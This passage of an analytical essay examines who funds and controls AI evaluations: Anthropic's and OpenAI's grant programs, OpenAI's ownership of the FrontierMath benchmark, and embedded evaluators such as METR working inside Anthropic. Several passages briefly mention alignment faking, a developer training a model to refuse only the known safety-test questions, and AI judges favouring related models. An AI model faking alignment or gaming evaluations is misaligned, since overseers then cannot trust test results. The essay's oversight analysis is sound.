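Anthropic's staff reviewed proposals as they came in and contacted the applicants who interested them. Unlike the AI Safety Fund, the company published no scoring criteria or range of grant sizes. According to the application page, quoted in The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*, successful applicants would first design and carry out a small pilot within a few weeks. If it went well, Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024), the company had hired a full-time coordinator and might also invest in the most promising projects or acquire them.

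This is closer to procurement than to grantmaking. Pilots let small teams start quickly and limit Anthropic's losses on bad ideas, but they also make the larger payment depend on Anthropic's opinion of the first results. Suppose a three-person firm writes 20 hacking puzzles and finds that Anthropic's newest model can solve 15. Anthropic might well be pleased, because it had asked for tests that reveal real danger. It might also decide that the puzzles were unrealistic and end the project, and outsiders could not tell whether that decision was technically sound or just convenient for the company. If Anthropic had bought a share of the firm, it could also influence the firm's other work, including tests of competitors' models.

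The application page allowed evaluators to distribute or sell their work to others, including governments, researchers and AI labs that focus on safety. That permission does not in itself let them publish Anthropic's scores on their tests. The Stack found it unclear whether Anthropic wanted to take over successful projects and offer them to customers itself, or to help a wider market develop.

Evaluators could also get advice from several Anthropic teams, including the Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities, and the finetuning and trust and safety teams. Their advice could be valuable because a test usually needs several rounds of revision, and people who work with a model every day know how such tests go wrong. But finetuning shapes how the finished model behaves, and finetuning staff who know an evaluation well may unintentionally train the model towards it. This would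 undermine the rule that a model should not have seen the test. An evaluator could guard against this by withholding part of the test from Anthropic until the model is complete, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any such arrangement.

### The reception in 2024

Some press coverage was favourable. PYMNTS's *AI Evaluation Initiative Could Boost Commercial Adoption*, for example, suggested that more reliable and comprehensive tests could greatly affect the market for AI. Other outlets objected to Anthropic's commercial interest, its power to define safety and its attention to catastrophes. Each objection fits some parts of the call's text but not others.

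SiliconANGLE warned that an AI company can profit from new benchmarks by using them to show that its models are better than others. BigDATAwire's *Anthropic Looks To Fund Advanced AI Benchmark Development* (2024) presented this as Anthropic's main motive. The company had just released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said, based mostly on its own tests, that the model beat its competitors.

A high score on a test of weapons knowledge does little to promote a model, however, and under Anthropic's policy it can add to the company's costs. The objection applies much better to the science questions, because a developer can use a hard science benchmark both to promote a model and to find where the next one needs to improve. Tests for dangers also have some commercial value, since customers and regulators may trust a company more if outsiders built its tests. BigDATAwire also wondered whether competitors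 such as Google and OpenAI would accept benchmarks that Anthropic had paid for. If they did, Anthropic would have played a large part in deciding how the industry measures safety.

Both outlets also worried that researchers would have to accept Anthropic's definitions of safety. This is largely true for tests tied to the safety levels, because these tests are meant to show whether a model has reached a threshold that Anthropic wrote. A researcher who disagreed with a threshold could build the test but not change the threshold. Applicants had more freedom elsewhere in the call. Under the first of the ten points, tests could use "human-expert level behavior" as an alternative to the levels, and two of the three priorities don't depend on the levels. On manipulation, Anthropic was asking outsiders for a theory it lacked.

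The third objection appears in Lin's *Anthropic to fund the creation of more reliable AI benchmarks*. Lin, a reporter, doubted that projects funded by Anthropic would be impartial. She added that some experts think talk of catastrophic and deceptive AI could distract people from more pressing regulatory issues. Yet Anthropic had also invited work on discrimination, dependence and economic effects, which are harms that may already be happening. Its emphasis partly supports the critics, though. Anthropic gave cybersecurity five sentences, with examples of what a good proposal might look like, and covered all the effects on society in one.

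Anthropic has since created separate programs for some of these subjects. The wellbeing grants cover dependence and psychological influence. For outside research on economic effects, Anthropic has set up a $200 million fund, 40 times the size of the wellbeing program. The fund is mainly for studying which policies would help workers and businesses adapt, so it will probably produce few tests of AI models, but it shows that the company is willing to spend a lot on a present-day concern.

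### What Anthropic is known to have funded

Anthropic has not published the 2024 initiative's budget, number of applications or recipients. An Anthropic employee later wrote in an online discussion that the company funds new third-party evaluators, but did not name them.

The most likely recipient in the public record is Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a "small pilot for new benchmark" for Anthropic in 2024. The date and the word "pilot" match the process on the application page, but Epoch AI doesn't connect the work to the initiative, and Anthropic could have commissioned it separately. Epoch AI gives no sum, subject or outcome. It lists the pilot among its collaborations and consultations, separately from donations, which suggests Anthropic was buying a service. According to the page, Epoch AI generally looks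 for full editorial independence over anything it can publish from such work, prefers projects with public results and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. No benchmark on the page carries Anthropic's name, so the project may not have gone beyond the pilot.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names three outside organisations that have tested the company's models: two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a non-profit evaluator. This does not show that any of them received money through the initiative, because an organisation can test a model without a grant from its developer.

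Some of the secrecy may be justified, because published test questions can end up in training data and details of a weapons test could help an attacker. But Anthropic could name a recipient and the general subject of a project without revealing any questions, as the Frontier Model Forum did for the 11 grants it announced in 2025. Without the names, neither readers of an Anthropic system card nor researchers who study the field can tell whether the company paid for an outside test that the card describes. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that developers have funded some of the outside evaluations of their own models, but its map can include only disclosed funding.

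Nobody outside the company can currently say how the money was divided, so the argument about Anthropic's priorities also remains unsettled. If half of it had gone to tests of discrimination and dependence, the critics would have been wrong about the initiative in practice, whatever the wording of the call, but they would have been right if all of it had gone to tests of hacking and weapons.

### The wellbeing grants of 2026

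The second program has a published budget of $5 million for outside research into how AI affects users' wellbeing. Anthropic also offered technical support and access to its models. Grantees would build open-source evaluations that any developer could use. The company hoped to attract clinicians, psychologists, and specialists in research methods.

Wellbeing is harder to test than most subjects. An evaluator can usually judge accuracy one answer at a time, but a conversation about someone's wellbeing may look harmless until much later. A person in distress might not mention self-harm at first. Diet and exercise advice that suits most people who want to lose weight could endanger someone with an eating disorder, and the only sign of the disorder may be a remark made 20 messages earlier. A test therefore has to follow long conversations and check whether the model detects changes in the person's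 situation.

*$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026) reports that individual grants would typically range from $500,000 to $1.5 million, so the $5 million would fund three to ten teams. Suggested topics included harmful emotional dependence and whether a model's replies prolong a conversation at the user's expense. The second topic is notable because longer conversations can be good business for a company that sells a chatbot. Its inclusion counts against the idea that developers will pay only for tests of remote or exotic dangers.

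Vota, who writes about technology in poorer countries, sees a gap in existing tests, which are mostly in English and based on clinical practice in North America and Europe. He cites work by Arnaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, who tested leading models on messages from people in crisis, drawn from 12 datasets. Some replies were generic or wrong for the user's location, and the problem was worst in cases of self-harm. A helpline number that doesn't work in the user's country is of little use, and people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where specialised mental health workers are scarce, may also have fewer alternatives to a chatbot.

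The number of users such tests concern is uncertain. Vota reports that in a sample of roughly 4.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the company's researchers classed 2.9% (about 130,000) as emotional or personal. The study covered only adults and gave no breakdown by country or language.

Applications closed on 21 September 2026. Anthropic planned to tell selected applicants by 5 October that they could submit full proposals, before awarding any money. The company had apparently not announced any recipients by early December, which is not surprising because reviewers would have needed time to read the full proposals. It is too early to compare the program's results with its promises.

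### How Anthropic wants wellbeing tested

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* also advises applicants on method. Its main requirement is that evaluators define exactly what counts as a pass or a failure and cite evidence for why it matters. The scenarios should vary in severity, tone and region, and clinicians should help design and check them. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 separate cases for a test with long conversations and 1,000 for a test with single questions. That is more realistic than its 2024 preference for thousands of tasks, because a believable conversation takes much longer to write than a science question.

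Anthropic also wants every test to measure both harmful answers and cases where the model refuses or hedges when it should help. For example, a test might contain 50 conversations in which the user is in danger and 50 in which someone just wants to talk about a bad day. A model that ends every conversation with a helpline number would do well on the first 50 and badly on the others, but it would rank first if the test included only the dangerous cases.

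The requirement is sound on clinical grounds because a cold refusal can hurt someone who has just asked for help, though developers also have a commercial reason to dislike excessive refusals, which irritate customers. How much weight each failure should have is still an open question. If an evaluator averages the two into one score, a model's pleasant replies in ordinary conversations could offset a few dangerous ones. Anthropic's advice to break down results by severity and score different qualities separately would help to prevent this.

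Anthropic is also wary of using AI models to grade responses. Most large tests need automatic grading because clinicians cannot read every conversation, but a model may score its own replies, or those of a closely related model, too highly. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to compare the automatic grades with those of human experts, publish how often they agree, and consider grading with a different model from the ones being tested. Following this advice would give outsiders a way to check the scores and make it hard for an evaluator to produce a flattering result by choosing a lenient grading model.

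Two of the requirements are hard to reconcile with the terms of the grants. Anthropic tells evaluators not to measure the risks of a consumer chatbot through the API, the interface that lets software send requests directly to a model, because the test should match the setting in which the risk arises. But according to Vota, grantees receive research access to the API, or credits. A team studying how the Claude app treats a distressed user might therefore have to use ordinary accounts, unless Anthropic made another arrangement.

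The other difficulty is that once an evaluation is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well without behaving any better with real users. In 2024 Anthropic asked for tests that models had not seen, and in 2026 it still listed this contamination as a fault to avoid. Grantees could partly solve the problem by publishing a method for generating new conversations and some examples. They would then have to keep checking that the new conversations were as difficult as the old ones, which would require funding after the grant ended.

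### OpenAI's grants for research on mental health

Anthropic was not the first developer to pay for outside work of this kind. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) describes a program of up to $2 million that opened on 1 December 2025 and closed to applicants less than three weeks later. OpenAI's application page (2025) set a range of $5,000 to $100,000 per project. The money came from the company, OpenAI Group PBC, not from the OpenAI Foundation.

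With grants of this size, OpenAI could support more teams than Anthropic but less ambitious work. A hundred thousand dollars might pay for a set of interviews, a collection of slang about suicide, or a guide to scoring conversations about grief, but it would cover little of the cost of a large clinical study. OpenAI invited research papers, datasets and examples of good replies as well as evaluations, so the program was only partly about testing. It gave low priority to for-profit organisations, which in practice ruled out much of the evaluation industry.

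OpenAI's suggested topics included how expressions of distress vary between cultures, how models should speak to teenagers, whether models repeat the stigma attached to mental illness and how they respond to images that suggest an eating disorder. OpenAI also wanted to learn how AI could encourage healthy behaviour. Most of these topics concern how well a chatbot recognises and answers someone who already has a problem. None explicitly covers whether heavy use of a chatbot can create one, for example by making a lonely person more dependent on it, although applicants could propose other subjects. Anthropic included dependence and prolonged conversations, which comes closer to testing whether the product itself causes harm.

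By its update of 28 January 2026, OpenAI had received more than 1,000 applications and notified the successful ones. It did not name them or say how many there were. The money would cover only 20 grants of the maximum amount, and most applicants would have received nothing even if the grants were much smaller. OpenAI said it was looking at ways to expand the work. The number of applications suggests that this subject had not stayed small for lack of interested researchers.

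### Answers to the five questions

The published terms allow a fairly direct comparison of the three programs.

| Question | Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Anthropic, an undisclosed amount | Anthropic, $5 million plus model access and technical support | OpenAI, up to $2 million |
| Who chooses the topics? | Anthropic sets priorities and leaves some threat models to applicants | Anthropic sets the field and suggests topics | OpenAI sets the field, and applicants may go beyond its examples |
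| Who chooses the recipients? | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic, with no reviewers named in its announcement | A panel of internal researchers and experts |
| Who controls access to the models? | Anthropic, which promised none in the call | Anthropic, which provides access to grantees | OpenAI, which promised none in its call |
| Who may publish? | Evaluators may distribute or sell their tests, but the terms for results are unknown | Grantees, without a veto or embargo | No terms stated in the call |

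Anthropic's largest change concerned publication. Vota reports that the company gives up any right to block or delay the findings of wellbeing grantees, who must disclose its funding in everything they produce. This protection is stronger than the AI Safety Fund's promise not to rule out critics. The open-source rule adds to it. In 2024 Anthropic could buy a finished test and become the only party to run it on a new model, whereas anyone with access to a chatbot can run an open test, compare several companies' products and check a developer's own score.

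The companies kept much more control over who receives the money. Anthropic describes the grantees' work as fully independent, and that may prove true once they have their grants, but the company still chooses the grantees. A psychologist who has publicly attacked AI companions might write an excellent proposal and lose to a safer candidate, and nobody outside the company would know. Letting a panel of outside clinicians choose would cost little and make the promise of independence easier to believe. The grants, worth up to about $1.5 million each, also give applicants a strong reason to be agreeable.

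Access depends on Anthropic in every case. The company has gone further with METR, giving some of METR's staff access like an employee's. Wellbeing researchers instead need to know what people say to chatbots, and developers hold nearly all of that information. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that when AI labs publish analyses of their data, they often answer their own questions rather than those of outside researchers. In a pilot earlier that year, Anthropic let three research groups design their own studies of how people use Claude. The company collected the data for them, and the groups analysed the combined results independently.

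Wellbeing grantees would benefit from a similar arrangement, since Anthropic advises them to check their simulated users against real patterns of use where possible. In announcing the grants, Anthropic offers money, models and technical support but does not mention usage data. A team could therefore publish freely on how Claude treats simulated users in distress, but would still need Anthropic's permission to find out how closely those users resemble real ones.

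## OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark

In 2024 OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to write FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI commissioned the work without an open call. Until late December, the public and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was funding it. Epoch also lists a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024.

### What FrontierMath tests and why it needed a sponsor

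Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, which a model submits as a short piece of code. Software can therefore mark the answers without anyone reading a proof. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, so models should not have been trained on them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Tiers 1 to 3 originally contained 300 problems, and in mid-2025 Epoch AI added 50 harder ones as Tier 4.

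Only people with advanced training can write and check FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI had to pay them. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that it approached several potential funders for the full benchmark before OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise. Epoch AI seems to have chosen the subject before looking for a sponsor, so OpenAI influenced the agenda mainly by agreeing to fund the project.

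Epoch AI has not published how much OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. A commenter on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems at $300 to $1,000 each, but the benchmark has 300, so it may well be too high.

### How the funding became public

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from naming the company publicly without permission, which it requested before the announcement but did not receive until December. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper do not mention OpenAI.

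On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its new model o3 and reported that it had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. The previous best was 2%. The fifth version of the paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support. Epoch AI had not yet said that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

OpenAI's access to the problems became public in January 2025, after a forum post drew attention to the company's funding of the benchmark. The post's author pointed out that the mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in popular online editors. They were trying to keep the questions from leaking while OpenAI already had a copy. Some commenters also thought contributors had probably seen their work as an early warning of dangerous capabilities, and would not have agreed to help a developer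 measure its own progress.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied under the post that the group had made a mistake. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funder and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Some mathematicians knew that an AI lab was paying, but not which one.

In an official clarification a few days later, Epoch AI said the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. This is compatible with the earlier account if the contract only forbade naming OpenAI, but in that case Epoch AI could have told every contributor about the industry funding and didn't. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that the group had told only the contributors who explicitly asked.

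### Who owns the problems and who can see them

OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned for Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI may test any company's model on them and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI therefore has better access to the test than any other developer.

The usual protection against this is a holdout set, which consists of problems that the evaluator keeps back. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that one already existed. Around the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it. The official clarification confirmed this and added that OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 held-out problems, but not their solutions.

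The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this an illusion of a holdout. A company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them, and no rival could prepare in the same way. He is right that withholding only the solutions offers weak protection against a company determined to cheat, but it does protect against carelessness, such as accidentally including a file of solutions in the training data.

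Epoch AI did better with Tier 4, where it kept some problems entirely to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact division of the problems that were not public, before a revision of the benchmark in June 2026:

| Set | OpenAI has problem and solution | OpenAI has problem only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 (290 problems) | 237 | 53 | 0 |
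| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 28 | 0 | 20 |

### Whether OpenAI trained on the test

Epoch AI has admitted the late disclosure and the unequal access. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained a model on the problems, though the jump in scores from 2% to 25% made many people suspect it. At the time, the only safeguard was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Commenters urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing, but one contributing mathematician doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI was complying.

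Glazer thought o3's score was genuine, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that he said Epoch AI could not vouch for it without testing the model on held-out problems. Romer predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3.

Epoch AI did later test the released version of o3, so Romer was too pessimistic, but the results were well below OpenAI's headline figure. Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the model came third, behind two other OpenAI models, the better of which scored between 15% and 19%. Glazer reported that the smaller o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch AI's own test. He noted that OpenAI had announced two scores for each model, one of about 10% or less and one of at least 25%, and that Epoch AI did not know what the higher scores meant.

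This kind of gap is not evidence of training on the test problems. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, allowed more computing for each problem, or used a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290). If the model had memorised answers, it should have been able to reproduce many of them in Epoch AI's runs too, provided the released model was the same one OpenAI had tested.

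The held-out problems provide better evidence, because a model that had learned the solutions should do much better on the problems OpenAI holds than on the rest. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. But on Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were in the held-out set, compared with the three or four expected from an even spread.

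These results make large-scale memorisation unlikely, but the samples are small. By a rough calculation, the ten-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the results don't rule out a real, moderate advantage. Both models were also released long after o3, and no comparable figures exist for the score that started the argument.

OpenAI could also have benefited from the benchmark without training on any of its problems. Developers try out many versions of a model, and they can use a hard test with known answers to see which version is improving. Several commenters considered this the more realistic worry. Comparing scores on held-out problems with scores on the rest can't detect this use, because a training method chosen this way would probably improve both. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath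 data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but outsiders have no way to confirm this.

Any advantage OpenAI had did not keep it in the lead. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that its system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems (48%), compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the system's developers never saw them, but the system had no compute limit, which makes the comparison less fair. The following month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the revised benchmark with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

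### What Epoch AI changed

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In June 2025, Sevilla said that for future benchmarks Epoch AI would keep ownership, name the funders at release, and give AI companies equitable access, either by publishing the benchmark or by offering access for a fee.

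None of this undid the original deal. OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4, and it received exclusive access to more than half of those problems, though the holdout and the disclosure improved for that tier. Epoch AI now prints a notice of OpenAI's funding and exclusive access beside the benchmark's results, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats it.

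The newer benchmarks are a fairer test of the promises. FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026, consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and that anyone may buy access to the checking programs. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, but its rivals could have bought the same access, which they could not do with the original benchmark. There were also no known solutions to leak.

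Epoch AI removed privileged access altogether in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which published the list of 68 unsolved problems and the code for running the test. Epoch AI still needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. Only one of the five models in the first round solved any problems, and it was an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### What a reader can check from the list of clients

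Epoch AI's list of funders and clients includes OpenAI for the development of FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025, and for an audit of the benchmark's data and work on a checking program for Open Problems in 2026. It also includes Google DeepMind for a joint report in 2024 and 2025, model evaluations in 2025, and the test of the company's AI co-mathematician in 2026, and xAI for model evaluations in 2025.

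With this list, readers can check whether a company whose model scored well was a client, and see how Epoch AI treats clients whose models do badly. For example, xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%. Technical errors affected eight of the 48 attempts, so the model may have been slightly better than that. The payment clearly did not buy a flattering result, though one case proves little about Epoch AI's other contracts.

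In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed. This was probably the OpenAI audit on the list, in which case OpenAI supported correcting the benchmark as well as building it. Scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed similar, so the errors do not seem to have favoured OpenAI. But restricting access to the problems had probably made the errors harder to find, since few outsiders could look for them.

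Epoch AI's list gives sums for most donations but none for its company contracts, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000, so readers cannot calculate what share of its income comes from developers. The largest listed donation, $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, suggests that Epoch AI could survive losing a client, but readers would need the missing figures to be sure.

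The list also doesn't give the terms of each contract. Someone who read only "Developing the FrontierMath benchmark" would not learn that OpenAI owned the problems, which was the more important fact in 2024. Epoch AI discloses some relationships elsewhere on its website. For example, it acknowledges that Google DeepMind supported the research behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

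Epoch AI also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. This is a weaker financial interest than a large stake in one developer, but Epoch AI does not name the companies, so readers can't tell whether they include developers whose models it tests.

### How far the case applies to safety evaluations

FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, and no developer has to delay a release because its model scores well on it. But a developer could use the same arrangement for a test of dangerous capabilities, paying an outsider to write the questions and keeping a copy. It would usually want a low score on a test of help with biological weapons, whereas OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath. If it had the questions in advance, it could train the model to refuse those particular requests while leaving it willing to answer similar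 ones. A holdout set would help expose this, for the same reason it helps in mathematics.

FrontierMath and safety evaluations differ most in how they are marked. A program can check a FrontierMath answer, and who pays for the benchmark doesn't change whether the answer is right. Safety evaluations often rely on someone's opinion of whether a reply was dangerous or a refusal reasonable. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, published in ICLR Blogposts, shows how these opinions can favour a client even when everyone acts in good faith. In its experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for two firms that each sell training data and also judge models. The researchers trained one model on each firm's answers, then had both firms judge the two models' replies to 805 queries. The Claude judge preferred the model trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time, while the GPT-4o judge was almost evenly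 split.

Evaluators who test for weapons risks would also find it harder to copy Epoch AI's eventual solution of publishing everything, because their tests often have to stay private. The public then depends on evaluators to say who owns the questions and which developers have seen them.

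## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer admit such a team, and said Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company follows its safety practices. They would also help assess, both during and after training, a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intended.

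A grantee who builds a benchmark usually works outside the company, on a model that customers already have. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases it, and talk to employees. They can therefore study matters that the AI Safety Fund's rule about deployed models excluded, such as a model the company uses only internally. They may also find problems that no one thought to include in a call for proposals, which would weaken the developer's control of the agenda.

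### Accenture, METR and SecureBio

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. (Faculty is apparently the firm that won an AI Safety Fund grant in 2025 as Faculty AI.) Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026), though it may pay the firm less than that.

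The next evaluator was METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees have equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what falls within them.

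Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR, whose money comes mainly from donors. It is unclear what Accenture may publish and whether Anthropic can redact or block its findings. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which built the Virology Capabilities Test. The terms of that work on payment, access and the right to publish are unclear. SecureBio has already received some money from AI developers through its AI Safety Fund grants. Anthropic's talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, were at an early stage in October.

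### Anthropic's criteria for independence

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, such as when a model only pretends to accept the aims of its training. It says they also need independence, so they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture fits this description only in part. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even if Anthropic paid it the whole $1 billion over five years, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue. The firm as a whole would not depend on Anthropic, but Faculty is much smaller and might depend on it.

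Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer. According to Stanciuc, no other organisation has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found something seriously wrong with Claude, they would be criticising software their own employer relies on. Anthropic sees Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice. That may be so, but it doesn't reduce the conflict of interest.

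In the same announcement, Stanciuc reports, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better than direct payment, and that it was paying Accenture because neither existed yet. This is a fair description. The AI Safety Fund does pool money, but its original sum was only about 1% of the $1 billion that Anthropic alone expects to invest here, and an association of developers now runs it. Still, Anthropic could have offered some of its money to start a better pooled fund.

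According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, ways governments could fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence. It has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### What METR accepts from developers

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at those employees' direction.

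The rule used to be looser. In an earlier forum post, Beth Barnes of METR said the organisation was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed these gifts as one example of a conflicting incentive and free access to models as another. Several labs provided that access for METR's general research as well as for particular evaluations.

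METR has since stopped using the first of these routes but still uses the second. It uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. Developers charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text, so free tokens amount to free computing. METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose any that remain in its reports on companies.

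Free tokens are less of a problem than cash in one way, since METR can't pay salaries with them, but they do replace money it would otherwise have to spend or raise. How much this matters depends on whether METR could manage without them. According to METR's *Updates*, by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It could probably use some of that to pay for public models if a developer withdrew the free tokens. But it would still need the developer's consent to access internal systems or test an unreleased model, which makes access harder to replace than money for an organisation in this position.

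### From a veto to redactions

METR had examined Anthropic's work for a year before its staff began working inside the company. For the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a pilot assessment, which became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

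METR agreed to one review, published on 20 October 2026, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so the terms were still restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led to minor changes that did not alter their conclusions. Reviewers may write more cautiously when they know a company can veto their work, even if it never does. Nothing suggests that happened here, but readers would have no way to find out.

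Two reports dated 5 November give a better idea of the newer terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is a safety question because a company whose models do more and more of its research might improve them faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

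METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR provides a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. It also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might interpret it differently if they could see it.

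Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to any competitor, and a faster race could make the whole industry less safe. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the material they would have agreed to withhold for safety reasons alone.

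The scope of the redaction right is also uncertain. EconoTimes describes predefined categories of sensitive information, but METR writes that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the report. Either the categories are very broad or this assessment had separate terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported the October announcement under a headline stating that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. The headline is accurate about METR's conclusions but overstates METR's freedom to publish its evidence.

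METR used the access it had to write the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

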